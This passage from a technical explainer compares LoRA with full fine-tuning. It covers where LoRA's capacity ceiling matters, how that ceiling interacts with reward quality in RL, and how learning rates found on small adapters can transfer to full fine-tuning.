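Whether LoRA's lower ceiling matters depends on the task and the scale of training. On billions of tokens of raw code, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning at any rank tested. In RL on school mathematics, even rank 1 was enough to match it. A team that fine-tunes a model on a modest set of examples may never reach LoRA's limit, but a laboratory that continues pretraining will.

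The limit can also depend on the rest of the recipe. In the rubric experiment, LoRA and full fine-tuning showed no difference with the weakest reward, so a team that compared them only in that setting would sensibly have chosen LoRA. The team would then have seen no benefit from improving the reward, although the same change raised full fine-tuning's score by more than three points. *Judging the Judges* suggests that the adapter's capacity limited the score. LoRA runs that had learned very little, perhaps because of a poor learning rate, would look much the same, so the team would need to check the tuning before concluding that the adapter was the cause.

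LoRA can make it less expensive to find a learning rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) studied a version of LoRA in which matrix B starts with random values, matrix A starts at zero and the scaling doesn't depend on rank. The best learning rate for this version was about the same at every rank and also suited full fine-tuning. A team could therefore search for the rate with small adapters and do only one full fine-tuning run.
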